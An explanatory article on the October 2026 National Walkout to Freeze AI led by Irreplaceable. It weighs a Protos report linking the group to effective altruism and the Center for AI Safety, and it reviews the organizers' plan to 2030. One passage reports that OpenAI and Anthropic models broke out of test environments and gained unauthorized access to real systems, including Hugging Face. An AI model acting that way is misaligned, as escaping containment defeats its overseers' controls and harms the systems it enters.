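# The October 2026 Student Walkout to Freeze AI and Its Ties to Effective Altruism

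## The October 20 walkout and how it came about

In the National Walkout to Freeze AI on Tuesday, 20 October 2026, students and activists rallied across the United States to demand a halt to the development of more advanced artificial intelligence. Irreplaceable, an advocacy group that had launched less than two months earlier, led the walkout. The rallies reached 50 cities and college campuses, according to *‘Freeze AI Now’* (2026), a report by the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED.

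On 3 September, Protos, a news site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, published *Effective altruism is back with an 'anti AI' campaign* (Wise, 2026). Its summary line described an "anti-AI student uprising" that was hiring for October and whose organizer had close ties to the effective altruism community. "Student uprising" is Protos's phrase. The organizers called the event a walkout, as did the story itself in places. Wise also cited a skeptic who considered the campaign astroturf, meaning one made to look like spontaneous public action while its real sponsor stays hidden.

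### Effective altruism and the Center for AI Safety

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to look for the ways to do the most good, and who direct their donations or careers accordingly. It has no membership list, so whether a person or group belongs to it is often a matter of opinion. The philosopher Peter Singer made its best-known argument in 1972, that someone who would muddy their clothes to save a child drowning in a pond has much the same duty to a child starving far away. The movement itself took shape in the late 2000s. Two former hedge-fund analysts started the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and in 2009 the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge a tenth of their income. A typical early recommendation was a charity that hands out malaria nets.

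The way effective altruists choose among causes led some of them from malaria nets to AI. They commonly ask how large a problem is, how few people are already working on it, and how much an extra person or dollar would help. Some of them applied those questions to the far future. They reasoned that human extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing, so even a small reduction in its probability would be very valuable. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), whose title refers to AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, persuaded many of them that AI was a likely source of such a catastrophe. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at about one in ten, higher than for any other single risk in the book. Very few people worked on the problem at the time, which made it an even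 higher priority by the movement's criteria.

Only part of EA made this move, and a large share of its money still goes to global health. People can also worry about AI without being effective altruists. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, came to that worry independently of EA. So the fact that Irreplaceable and effective altruists both fear an AI catastrophe is weak evidence for tracing the walkout to EA. Shared staff or money would be better evidence.

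Most of EA's money comes from a few very rich people. The largest donors are Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, who give mainly on the advice of the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype, is another large funder of work on AI risk.

Sam Bankman-Fried briefly belonged on that list. As a student, after a conversation with MacAskill, he took up "earning to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. He later founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and in early 2022 its charitable arm, the FTX Future Fund, began promising grants on a scale few in the movement had seen, many of them for work on AI. FTX collapsed that November. Billions of dollars in customer deposits had gone to his own trading firm. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in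 2023, and in 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

The scandal damaged EA's reputation as well as its funding. EA's leading figures had held Bankman-Fried up as a model, and critics argued that its focus on maximizing good outcomes had made it easier for him to excuse dishonest methods. MacAskill and others condemned the fraud, and Effective Ventures, the charity that housed several of EA's main organizations, agreed to return its FTX donations. People have associated EA with the scandal ever since, which helps explain why a cryptocurrency site would take an interest in a student protest about AI. FTX had also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. People close to EA have therefore funded both a leading AI developer and organizations that warn against AI development.

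One of the latter is the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit co-founded in 2022 by the machine-learning researcher Dan Hendrycks. Press reports connect Irreplaceable to EA through CAIS. It does technical research, trains newcomers to the field and lobbies for legislation through a sister organization. It is best known for the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk of May 2023, which called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, most of the major figures in AI theory and development signed it. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

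Open Philanthropy gave CAIS millions of dollars in its first years. Hendrycks has credited 80,000 Hours, a careers service that grew out of EA, with steering him toward AI safety, but he has said that he is not an advocate of effective altruism. CAIS can therefore fairly be called EA-funded, at least for those years, but calling it an EA organization is more contestable.

### The launch and the recruiting

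Other groups were already protesting AI when Irreplaceable began. PauseAI, which the Dutch entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded in 2023, has held lawful and mostly small demonstrations in several countries, calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI US is a separate organization with its own leadership. Stop AI, in the San Francisco Bay Area, turned to civil disobedience, and police arrested members who blocked the doors of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Marches had also begun to draw press photographers. Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026) includes a picture of demonstrators in San Francisco on 11 July 2026.

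Wise reported that the new group, Irreplaceable, launched on 28 August with veterans of the climate organizations Sunrise Movement and 350.org. KQED describes the founders as climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions. On its home page, the group promised "a say" in how companies use AI, through public control, "a stake" in the form of a fair share of the economic gains, and "a slowdown" to prevent the development of systems that pose existential risks. AI safety advocates would recognize the third goal. On its careers page, the group names superintelligence as the development it wants federal policy to prevent. The walkout was an early step in a longer campaign for federal legislation, which *Our Plan* sets out year by year to 2030.

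By the end of August the group was also hiring organizers, offering $2,000 a week to coordinate about a dozen campuses each. Wise described a plan for walkouts at more than 100 colleges in October. Both the hiring and the plan preceded the Protos story, which appeared on 3 September.

### The warnings of September

The subject became much bigger news five days later, on Tuesday, 8 September, when Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press story *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), published in Fortune.

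Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure of the race, but, as Stanciuc (2026) points out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he did not call it fake. He argued that researchers could see the hazards and carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also believed that private companies should not make this decision alone.

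Skeptics have long suspected that such warnings are advertising, since calling a product dangerous also implies that it is powerful. Both Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, which made the suspicion somewhat more plausible. But it fits Coxon poorly, because he left the industry altogether and, as Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop*, gave up his equity to do so.

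Colleagues who had stayed in their jobs then spoke up. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic on alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this at more than 10% within the next decade. According to Stanciuc, he also said in the reply that he believed Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. On 10 September Leo Gao, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, wrote that AI might kill everyone and that "we need to slow down". The next day Joe Benton published an essay explaining that he had left a safety team at Anthropic "to hold AI companies accountable".

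These statements followed alarming news over the summer. OpenAI and Anthropic had announced, about a week apart, that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Politicians quickly took up Coxon's warning. Fortune reported that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

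On Saturday, 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies had to slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on preventing harm could keep up. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. His proposals included giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to AI companies, antitrust waivers so that American companies could agree on safety standards, and coordination with China and other foreign governments. According to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to giving evaluators this access, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right".

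Amodei called for a slowdown rather than the freeze the walkout demanded, and he wrote directly afterward that "progress will still seem fast". The organizers quoted his call on the page advertising the protest, Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, but left out that qualification. They also quoted the sentence in Hubinger's reply about killing all humans but omitted the one about Anthropic trying its best. The quotations are accurate but incomplete, and a student who read only that page could think the head of Anthropic was closer to the protesters than he was.

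The events of September cannot have caused the campaign, because Irreplaceable was recruiting paid organizers for October before Coxon resigned, but they may well have enlarged it. The organizers clearly thought the warnings would help, since they featured them prominently on the walkout page under the heading "In their own words". The page's list of partner organizations also grew from 18 names in one version to 22 in a later one, with additions such as the Campus Climate Network and New York Communities for Change. That growth is weak evidence of September's effect, because both versions date from after the resignation and coalitions tend to grow as an event approaches anyway. Sign-up figures from before and after 8 September would be better evidence.

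The campaign's wording changed from "a slowdown" on the early home page to "Freeze AI Now" on the walkout page. Coxon's warning in September may have contributed to the stronger slogan, but Wise had already written on 3 September that Irreplaceable wanted AI paused and placed under public control. If the campaign did harden its position, at least some of that change came before the warning.

### The day itself

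By October the campaign had become a coalition with a national sponsor and local hosts. Its partners included the consumer group Public Citizen, the union National Nurses United, the Women's March and the Sunrise Movement. A few partners, such as Humans in Control and Stop the AI Race, work specifically on AI. Neither PauseAI nor Stop AI was listed as a partner.

In Boston, for example, a state group called the Massachusetts AI Action Network sponsored the local event, while Irreplaceable sponsored the national one, as Boston 25 News reported two days beforehand in *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026). Organizers expected students from MIT, Harvard, Northeastern, Boston University, Wellesley, UMass and Tufts to leave class and gather outside the Massachusetts State House from 1 to 3 p.m., joined by professors and workers. The speakers were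 to cover jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety, a far wider set of grievances than the extinction risk that Coxon and Hubinger had written about.

In New York State, students walked out at SUNY Purchase and Fordham University. News 12 Westchester's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026) includes interviews with two seniors. Ryan Dolinsky, who studies math, computer science and social sciences, worried that AI would replace the entry-level jobs that graduates might otherwise take. Zoe Marks said that people could no longer write basic essays without AI.

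About two dozen protesters stood outside an OpenAI office in San Francisco, some with signs about data centers and water. Max Blair of Stop the AI Race gave a speech. Jeremy Ornstein, an organizer with Irreplaceable, led the rally. Wise had identified him seven weeks earlier as also working for the Center for AI Safety.

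## What Protos reported and how well it is supported

Wise based the Protos story on several facts, including Ornstein's second job. In fewer than 400 words, Wise presented Irreplaceable as an EA-linked group paying people to organize an "ostensibly grassroots" campaign. The story links to six outside sources: the form on which Irreplaceable recruited organizers, its privacy page, a profile of the group in *The Atlantic*, Ornstein's LinkedIn page, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum (the movement's main discussion site) and a critical post on the blog Pivot to AI.

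Most of the individual facts are supported. The connection to effective altruism is harder to assess because an organization can be tied to a movement in several ways. The two may share staff, the movement may have founded or funded the organization, or they may only share some goals. Wise described several kinds of tie without distinguishing between them, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

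### The paid organizers

Wise got the pay right. The recruitment form, *Distributed Organizer Contractor*, offers $2,000 a week for full-time work and proportionally less for part-time. The contract was to last six to eight weeks from 1 September, at 20 to 40 hours a week, so someone working full time for the whole contract would have earned $12,000 to $16,000. The form's job description does not mention Irreplaceable, but the group's own public advertisement, *Distributed Organizer*, has nearly the same text and names Irreplaceable as the employer. It offers $8,000 to $10,000 a month, which is about the same rate.

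The story is less clear about who would be paid. Shortly after giving the weekly rate, Wise wrote that Irreplaceable was "recruiting student protest leaders", and a reader could easily conclude that students would earn $2,000 a week for leading protests. The form is for contractors who would find and coach those students, and it does not mention paying the students. The form does not bar students from applying, but the job would still have been to organize other people's walkouts.

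Wise also wrote that each organizer would form political partnerships and run a program for digital creators. According to the form, organizers would work alongside a partnerships team and a creator program. The mistake is small, but it makes the operation look less staffed than it was, since Irreplaceable evidently had other people for that work. The phrase "media campaign" in the story's first sentence does not fit the job well either. Most of the listed duties are calls and meetings: pitching students on leading a walkout, meeting them regularly to set goals, and helping with "flaky teammates, admin pushback, low RSVPs". Applicants had to explain how they would help a student grow a walkout from a few people to a few hundred. They were also asked whether they knew students who might lead one, and at which schools.

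The figure of about a dozen campuses per organizer is correct, but it covers only the "flagship" campuses, where the organizer had to find the leaders. Organizers would also coach students at other campuses who had signed up on their own. Irreplaceable invited anyone to host a walkout through its event page, which also listed off-campus gatherings in places such as Leesburg, Georgia, and Portland, Maine. The form does not indicate how many local leaders the campaign expected to recruit and how many it expected to volunteer.

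The figure of more than 100 colleges was a target, which Wise reported on 3 September, almost seven weeks before the event. KQED later reported 50 cities and campuses. If all 100 campuses had been flagships, Irreplaceable would have needed eight or nine organizers, who would have cost roughly $100,000 to $145,000 in total at the full-time rate. The real cost could be well below that if many campuses organized themselves, or above it once the other teams are included. Many foundations, unions or wealthy individuals could afford either amount, so the pay is weak evidence of who was behind the walkout.

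The form does show that Irreplaceable paid professionals to look for student leaders. Whether that makes the protest astroturf depends on how the word is defined and on facts about sponsorship that a job advertisement can't show.

### Ornstein's two roles

The main evidence for shared staff is the claim that Ornstein worked for both Irreplaceable and CAIS. Wise writes that *The Atlantic* "identified" him as an Irreplaceable strategist "who concurrently serves" at CAIS, but only the link on "identified" goes to the magazine. The link on "serves" goes to Ornstein's LinkedIn page. The claim that he had a current job at CAIS therefore seems to rest at least partly on LinkedIn, where people write their own entries. A LinkedIn entry is good evidence that someone has held a job but somewhat weaker evidence that they still hold it, because people are often slow to update their profiles.

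*Meet the Fellows*, the EA Forum post that Wise cites for a different claim, also describes him. The post introduces the 14 members of the second Frame Fellowship, a ten-week program in San Francisco for people who explain AI safety on social media. The biography that Wise identifies as Ornstein's describes a campaign strategist at Irreplaceable and does not mention a current job at CAIS. However, each biography is only a few lines long, so the omission is not strong evidence against his having that job.

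According to the same biography, he had been the "public narrative lead" of the Sunrise Movement, the youth climate group, where he co-wrote widely shared advertisements and trained hundreds of spokespeople. The biography gives no sign that he came to the subject through effective altruism.

If Ornstein did hold both jobs at once, CAIS may have kept him on its payroll while he built Irreplaceable, and so paid for some of the new group's work. Or he may have split his week between two unrelated jobs, which would be much weaker evidence of a link between the organizations. Wise did not report what Ornstein did at CAIS, how much time he spent there or who paid him, and named no one else who worked for both organizations.

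The fellowship is another connection, which Wise did not pursue. It ran from 7 September to 15 November, overlapping with the walkout, and offered fellows access to funding and production resources. Ornstein was to use it to make *Human Intelligence*, a show in which he would ask strangers on the streets of San Francisco big questions about AI. Any money he received through Frame would have been for that show, so it would tie one strategist to an AI safety program without making the program a sponsor of the walkout.

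The story's summary line is unclear about who has close ties to the EA community. It attributes them to the uprising's "organizer," which suggests a person, but the article identifies no individual in that role, only a group, Irreplaceable, and one of its strategists, Ornstein. If the organizer is Irreplaceable, the ties run mostly through CAIS. If it is Ornstein, they are a job at CAIS, whose co-founder has said that he is not an advocate of effective altruism, and a place in a fellowship that its founder announced on the EA Forum. Neither fact establishes that Ornstein is an effective altruist. "Close ties to an AI safety nonprofit that EA donors have funded" would have been accurate.

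### Whether Irreplaceable began at CAIS

The story's strongest evidence is in its last paragraph. According to the biography in *Meet the Fellows*, Irreplaceable "originated from the Center for AI safety" as a "cross-partisan grassroots movement", and Wise reported this accurately. The post's title now differs from the one in the address Wise linked to, but it is the same post.

The statement's timing and source are good reasons to take it seriously. Wise dates the post to 27 August, the day before Irreplaceable launched and a week before the Protos story, so nobody wrote it to answer or support an accusation. The post is also friendly to the group. Frame wanted to show off its new fellows and had no obvious motive to invent a connection that critics would later use against one of them. But a link to CAIS would have impressed EA Forum readers, which might have encouraged some exaggeration.

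The people behind Frame were also in a position to know. Akshyae Singh, who runs the fellowship, has argued on the forum that audiences trust speakers they can relate to and that AI safety needs a wider range of them. A co-founder who wrote an earlier post about how the program began, *The quest to find the next big communicators in AI safety*, had run events and campaigns for online creators with organizations including CAIS. One of those campaigns drew more than 2.5 million views through five creators. Another fellow in Ornstein's group was to work with CAIS during the program. Fellowships commonly ask participants to supply their own biographies, so Ornstein may have written the line about Irreplaceable's origin, although the post does not indicate who wrote it.

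Still, this is one clause in a promotional post by a third organization, and "originated from" could mean several things. CAIS staff may have had the idea and then left to pursue it independently, or CAIS may have set the group up, paid its first expenses and kept some say over what it does. A statement from CAIS or Irreplaceable, or the paperwork that created the new group, would be much better evidence of what happened.

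The material that a prospective protester was most likely to see does not mention CAIS. Irreplaceable's home page describes the group as "everyday Americans, coming together to take our future back" and "a people-powered movement", and names no founder, employee or parent organization. CAIS is also missing from the group's published plan and from the list of 22 partners on the walkout page. Its absence from that list is weak evidence either way, because an organization that had launched the group might not join as a partner, and one with no connection to the group would also be missing.

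The site has a separate page headed "Founder's Note", where one would expect an account of the group's beginnings, but Wise did not discuss it. The other pages therefore don't establish that Irreplaceable hid its origin. One can fairly conclude only that someone close to CAIS told effective altruists about the origin on a public forum, while the pages used to recruit students left it out.

### Founders, legal form and donors

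Wise names no founder or director of Irreplaceable. The story links to *The Atlantic* for its claim that veterans of the Sunrise Movement and 350.org were present at the launch. Ornstein's biography independently supports the Sunrise connection, but Wise names no one from 350.org. Saying that Irreplaceable launched "with veterans" of those groups is also a looser claim than saying that they founded it. KQED goes further, reporting that climate activists were among the founders.

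Irreplaceable could have started at CAIS and still have organizers with climate backgrounds. CAIS was mainly a research and policy organization, so if it wanted a mass movement, it would have needed experienced organizers. Similarly, Vael Gates founded Humans in Control, one of the walkout's partners, because grassroots advocacy seemed to be missing from efforts to put safeguards on AI, and on 10 August Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, became its executive director. So experienced climate organizers were taking jobs in AI campaigning. Their presence at Irreplaceable makes it more likely that the group could organize a real protest, but it does not show who was paying.

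According to Wise, Irreplaceable's privacy page names an Education Fund and an Action Fund, which is the best clue to the group's legal form. American advocacy groups often use such names for two linked nonprofits. The education fund is usually a charity under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, so gifts to it are deductible, but it may do only limited lobbying and may not support candidates. The action fund is usually a "social welfare" organization under section 501(c)(4), which can lobby freely and take some part in elections, but gifts to it are not deductible. CAIS has a similar arrangement with its lobbying affiliate. The job advertisement lists Irreplaceable as a nonprofit, which fits this reading. But the names don't prove legal status, and new groups sometimes operate for a year or two as a project of an existing charity, which receives their donations and runs their payroll.

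Wise correctly reports that the privacy page names no donors, but this is less significant than it seems, because a privacy page explains what an organization does with visitors' personal data, and few organizations would list their funders there. The story's broader statement that the group's public pages do not identify its financiers is more relevant, and it is consistent with the home page, the plan and the walkout page, none of which names a donor.

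Federal law generally does not require either type of nonprofit to name its donors to the public, and many advocacy groups across the political spectrum keep them private. It is reasonable to argue that a group demanding public control over powerful companies should disclose its donors anyway, but that argument is not evidence of who they are.

Irreplaceable's home page does ask visitors to donate through ActBlue, a payment platform that serves Democratic candidates and progressive nonprofits. That is slightly at odds with the "cross-partisan" label in Ornstein's biography. The group was seeking small donations this way, but the page does not show how much it raised. Small donations are unlikely to have paid for the first organizers, since Irreplaceable was offering full-time contracts from 1 September, four days after its launch. Someone had probably committed money before then.

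Wise implies that CAIS funded the group. The story complains that the public is left "guessing about who is funding it, even though" *The Atlantic* had identified Ornstein as working for both organizations. The words "even though" imply that Ornstein's employment answers the funding question. Sharing an employee is a reason to ask CAIS whether it paid for the group, but doesn't show that CAIS did.

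Tax filings may eventually settle this. A nonprofit that uses the calendar year normally has until May 2027 to file its 2026 return, and can get an extension to November. Irreplaceable's own return would show its total income, its officers and its highest-paid staff, though the public version would probably leave out donors' names. CAIS's return would be more useful, because a charity has to list the U.S. organizations to which it gives more than $5,000, so a direct grant to Irreplaceable should appear. Money that passed through a donor-advised fund, an account from which a donor recommends gifts, would be much harder to trace.

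### The money behind CAIS

Wise calls CAIS "effective altruism-funded" without citing a source, but the description is well supported for the organization's early years. According to its grant records, Open Philanthropy gave CAIS about $5.2 million for general support in 2022 and about $4 million more in 2023. A separate grant of about $1.4 million paid for a fellowship that brought philosophers to CAIS to work on AI risk. Together these grants total more than $10 million, a large sum for a nonprofit that began in 2022.

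These grants show that a funder at the center of EA helped build CAIS, but not who was funding CAIS in the summer of 2026, when Irreplaceable launched. None of them went to Irreplaceable. To connect Open Philanthropy's money to the walkout, one would have to show that CAIS spent some of its funds on the new group, and then consider whether the original donors knew or approved. Wise offers no evidence for either step.

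The financial tie is therefore partly documented. EA money went to CAIS, and Irreplaceable seems to have begun there. It is reasonable to suspect that CAIS also paid some of Irreplaceable's early costs, because organizations usually do that for projects they start. I would give more weight to that suspicion than to Ornstein's employment alone, but it is still an inference from the group's origin.

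### FTX and the effective altruism agenda

In a paragraph about cryptocurrency, Wise mentions Sam Bankman-Fried and two of his former colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Gary Wang, whom the story calls "other criminals who worked with him at FTX". The story is illustrated with artwork that Protos made when Wang testified in 2023, and it links to two older stories about Effective Ventures and its FTX money. Ellison and Wang pleaded guilty to their part in the fraud. But mentioning the three only reminds readers of the worst thing people associate with effective altruism, because Wise shows no connection between any of them and Irreplaceable, which launched almost four years after FTX collapsed.

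Protos's passage on FTX would have been more relevant if it had mentioned that FTX helped to fund CAIS, the organization from which Irreplaceable reportedly came. In October 2023, lawyers for the bankrupt FTX told a court that it had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, and they asked for permission to demand records about the money. The payments are not evidence that CAIS took part in the fraud, which came to light only in November 2022, and they are too old to show who paid for a protest in 2026.

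Shared beliefs are easier to document than money, since Irreplaceable lists preventing existential risks among its goals on its home page. It also says there that technology executives admit they are "building a doomsday machine". But it puts jobs, children's safety and electricity bills first, and those are not distinctively EA concerns.

Wise goes beyond shared beliefs in writing that the campaign wants AI "paused and placed under public control, allowing effective altruists to recommend further policy changes". The part about a pause and public control is a fair paraphrase of the recruitment form, but neither the form nor the group's plan mentions effective altruists, let alone gives them a role in deciding policy. The sentence makes Wise's own interpretation look like part of Irreplaceable's stated program.

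The heading over that passage, "Effective altruists want you to vote for AI regulators", has a similar problem. The form connects the walkout to the midterm elections with the line "Two weeks later, we will go vote", but it names no candidate or party and gives no sign that effective altruists wrote it. The heading might seem fair to someone who already accepted that EA controlled Irreplaceable, but the story needed to show that control first. The obvious way to try was to ask who had paid for the launch and what part CAIS still played. Wise does not report asking Irreplaceable, CAIS or Ornstein those questions, and quotes no answers from them.

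## The organizers' case and their plan to 2030

Irreplaceable's case for the walkout is mainly about who gets to decide. According to its home page, "a handful of rich and powerful tech executives" in Northern California are trying to write the future of civilization for everyone else. They and their investors stand to make a great deal of money, while other people bear the harms, which the group says already include lost jobs, less safe children and higher electricity bills. And some of the people building the technology say it could kill everyone.

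This argument holds even if a catastrophe is unlikely. If Hubinger was right to put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, private companies are imposing an enormous risk on people who never agreed to it. If he was wrong, the companies still employ senior people who believe their industry may kill everyone but work there anyway, which gives little reason to leave the decision to them. American law does not let a power company license its own nuclear reactor or a drug company approve its own drugs, and people can support those rules without thinking that most reactors will melt down.

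The organizers rely heavily on testimony from inside the industry. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes seven people, five of whom work or have worked for AI companies. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on 14 September that "we could lose control of the future to AI". Quoting insiders is a sensible choice, because nobody can easily dismiss Altman as ignorant about AI or hostile to it. The other two people quoted are Senator Sanders and Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut. Murphy described "a blind race to build a death machine first".

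None of the quotations supports the home page's claim that executives admit "they don't care, as long as the money keeps coming", and about two weeks after the group launched, Amodei was publicly asking for a slowdown. Coxon's explanation, the fear that a competitor would pull ahead, fits the evidence better and is also a better argument for legislation. Public shaming would do little to reduce that fear. A law binding every American company would remove much of the reason to race, although foreign competitors would remain.

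The group is not against AI as such, though Protos labeled the campaign "anti-AI". On its home page, the group looks forward to AI that "expands our creativity, speeds up science, and benefits all of us".

### A say, a stake and a slowdown

The first of Irreplaceable's three aims is "a say", meaning that "everyday Americans should decide how and where AI gets used", instead of companies that want to "surveil, scam, and replace us". The group does not say how people would decide. Congress, local referendums and union contracts could each give people some control, with very different results.

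"A stake" means "an economy that works for all of us", not only for the AI companies and their executives. This is the vaguest of the three. Neither the home page nor the group's plan proposes a tax, a public shareholding or any other way of sharing the gains.

The third aim is more specific. The group wants to "prevent the development of AI systems that pose existential risks", which amounts to a ban on one class of systems. Calling this "a slowdown" is slightly misleading, because such a ban could leave most AI work going at full speed, and a slower pace without a ban would only postpone the dangerous systems. The walkout's demand for a freeze is broader than either, since it covers more advanced AI in general.

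The aims could also conflict. People with a real say might choose faster AI, perhaps because they want new medicines sooner, and a stake in the gains is worth less if a slowdown makes them smaller. Most political programs contain such tensions, and the group would probably have to settle them only when someone drafted a bill. Until then, having several aims gives people who care about just one of them a reason to join. Students protesting in Boston wanted both greater public oversight and a national freeze, according to Boston 25 News.

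### The plan, year by year

In its plan, Irreplaceable argues that AI companies are "betting that our anger stays fragmented". A town fights a data center, a parent complains about a chatbot, and a worker complains about a layoff, but no single complaint is large enough to worry Congress. The group wants to join these complaints into a movement that can win federal legislation. The plan ends with the line "They have the money. We have each other", and adds that "there are a lot more of us".

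In 2026, the organizers aim to build a base by "bringing millions of people into the fight". They believe that the anger already exists and only needs organizing. There is good evidence of such anger about data centers. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by The Nation (2026), Americans opposed having an AI data center built in their community by 65% to 24%, with electric bills as the leading concern. But people can object to a data center near their home, as many would to a landfill or a prison, without objecting to AI. The poll therefore shows that the organizers have many people to recruit, but not that those people would support a freeze.

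The group wants to convene a coalition in 2027 to write "a shared federal agenda on AI". It would bring together unions, parents, religious leaders, and campaigners on climate, consumer rights and child safety, as well as people from schools, hospitals and other workplaces. The three aims are vague partly because the plan leaves the details to this coalition, so students walked out in October 2026 before the agenda had been written.

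The plan for 2028, a presidential election year, is to make AI "an issue nobody can dodge". Every politician who wants the movement's support would have to endorse a say, a stake and a slowdown. Other groups were already trying something similar in 2026. Less than a month before the midterm elections, *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, Semafor, 7 October 2026) reported that Guardrails Action had warned politicians of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulations. Such a threat works only if politicians believe the group can sway votes, so Irreplaceable may have good reason to wait until it has more members.

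In 2029 the movement would press a new president and Congress to pass a law within the first hundred days. The law would protect workers and families, defend freedoms and draw "a hard line against catastrophic risk". Members of Congress who sided with the AI companies would face "hundreds of angry people at every town hall". Two hundred people in each of the 435 House districts would total 87,000, so this part of the plan needs far fewer people than the millions the plan calls for in 2026, provided they live in the right districts.

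This is the hardest step. Donald Trump cannot be elected again, so a new president will take office in January 2029, but the movement cannot count on a sympathetic one. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. The main way around that, budget reconciliation, is limited to measures that affect taxes and spending, so Congress could probably use it to tax AI companies but not to ban dangerous systems. The slowdown would therefore need support from both parties unless the Senate changed its rules.

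Finally, the organizers want "binding regulations" in place by 1 January 2030, including "a legal wall" against AI that endangers people and the planet. That date is about eight months after the president's first hundred days end. Congress often leaves the details of a law to a federal agency, which must then publish a draft and consider public comments, a process that commonly takes more than a year. To meet the deadline, Congress would probably have to write the main prohibitions into the law itself.

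### What the plan takes from the climate movement

The group's executive director is Phil Aroneanu, a co-founder of 350.org who spent two decades running climate and democracy campaigns. He appears in Hill Heat's *AI, Climate, and the Future of Work* (2026), the notice for a public conversation that Irreplaceable held in a New York bar during Climate Week in September. The notice argues that the environmental and labor stories of AI are one story, in which a few Silicon Valley billionaires try to concentrate wealth and power in their own hands. Climate campaigners have long made a similar argument that a few oil companies profit while everyone else bears the consequences.

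The organizing method is also similar. In October 2009, 350.org supplied a date and a slogan, and volunteers held more than 5,000 events around the world. Irreplaceable similarly set the date of the walkout and invited anyone to host one. The 2028 step resembles the pledges the Sunrise Movement and its allies asked candidates to sign, such as a promise to refuse money from fossil fuel executives.

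Student walkouts were also familiar to these organizers. Sunrise Movement's *Sunrise Hubs organize the largest student walkouts of Trump Presidency* reports that more than a thousand students on four campuses in Washington, DC, left class to protest the National Guard's deployment there. Fossil Free Memo's *Notes on a Week When Everyone’s Out in the Streets* describes a walkout at more than 55 California schools in support of the Polluters Pay Climate Superfund Act, which would make fossil fuel companies help pay for the damage from climate change. The California students had an advantage over those who walked out in October 2026 because they could ask their legislators to vote for a particular bill, whereas Irreplaceable's plan doesn't name one.

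Climate organizers had their own reasons to take up AI as an issue. The Green New Deal Network, a coalition of climate, labor and social justice groups, closed on 31 December 2025. *Climate activists take on a new foe* (Yoder, 2026), published in Grist, reported that the movement had lost momentum in Washington and was finding new energy in local fights against data centers. Saul Levin, the network's former campaigns director, had already started a group chat for people opposing the centers. The article appeared two months before Irreplaceable launched, and it suggests that at least some climate activists came to the issue through concerns about electricity and water, without prompting from effective altruists.

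Bill McKibben, another co-founder of 350.org, made a different argument two weeks before the walkout. In *We Need a Human Environmentalism to Fight AI's Assault on Meaning* (McKibben, 2026), he argued that AI threatens to make people irrelevant by intruding on the activities that give their lives meaning. This concern would apply even if AI were perfectly safe and used no electricity. He called for a movement to put technology at the service of humanity, or else to contain it "if that is still possible".

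Irreplaceable's main historical example is the campaign for a nuclear freeze. On the walkout page, the group writes that a million people filled Central Park on 12 June 1982, after experts had called a freeze naive, and that "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". The rally was one of the largest protests in American history. But the two governments never adopted the freeze, and they did not sign their first treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles until December 1987. Historians disagree about how much the protests contributed. The line "They walked out in 1982" is also imprecise, since the rally was on a Saturday.

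### The partners and their reasons

By 16 October the walkout page listed 22 partner organizations. Those that work specifically on AI include Humans in Control, Stop the AI Race and Evitable, which the machine-learning researcher David Krueger founded. Four are environmental groups, including Food & Water Watch. Many of the others, such as Voters of Tomorrow, Make the Road States, UltraViolet and New York Communities for Change, organize young voters, immigrants, women or local communities.

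The coalition is therefore much broader than the AI safety movement, but it leans heavily left and includes no recognizably conservative organization. National Nurses United is the only national labor union in it, although KQED reported that union leaders were among Irreplaceable's founders. It also has no teachers' union or major religious body. The plan proposes to fill these gaps, among others, in 2027. They also matter for 2029, because progressive groups alone are unlikely to win 60 votes in the Senate.

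Irreplaceable lists its partners with links to their websites but doesn't say why they joined. Some partners' earlier campaigns help explain their interest. National Nurses United had objected for years to hospitals using AI in ways that override nurses' judgment. Public Citizen petitioned federal regulators in 2023 to restrict deceptive AI-generated campaign ads, and in December 2025 Food & Water Watch led more than 200 groups in asking Congress for a moratorium on new data centers. A national walkout is also the kind of grassroots advocacy that Gates founded Humans in Control to provide.

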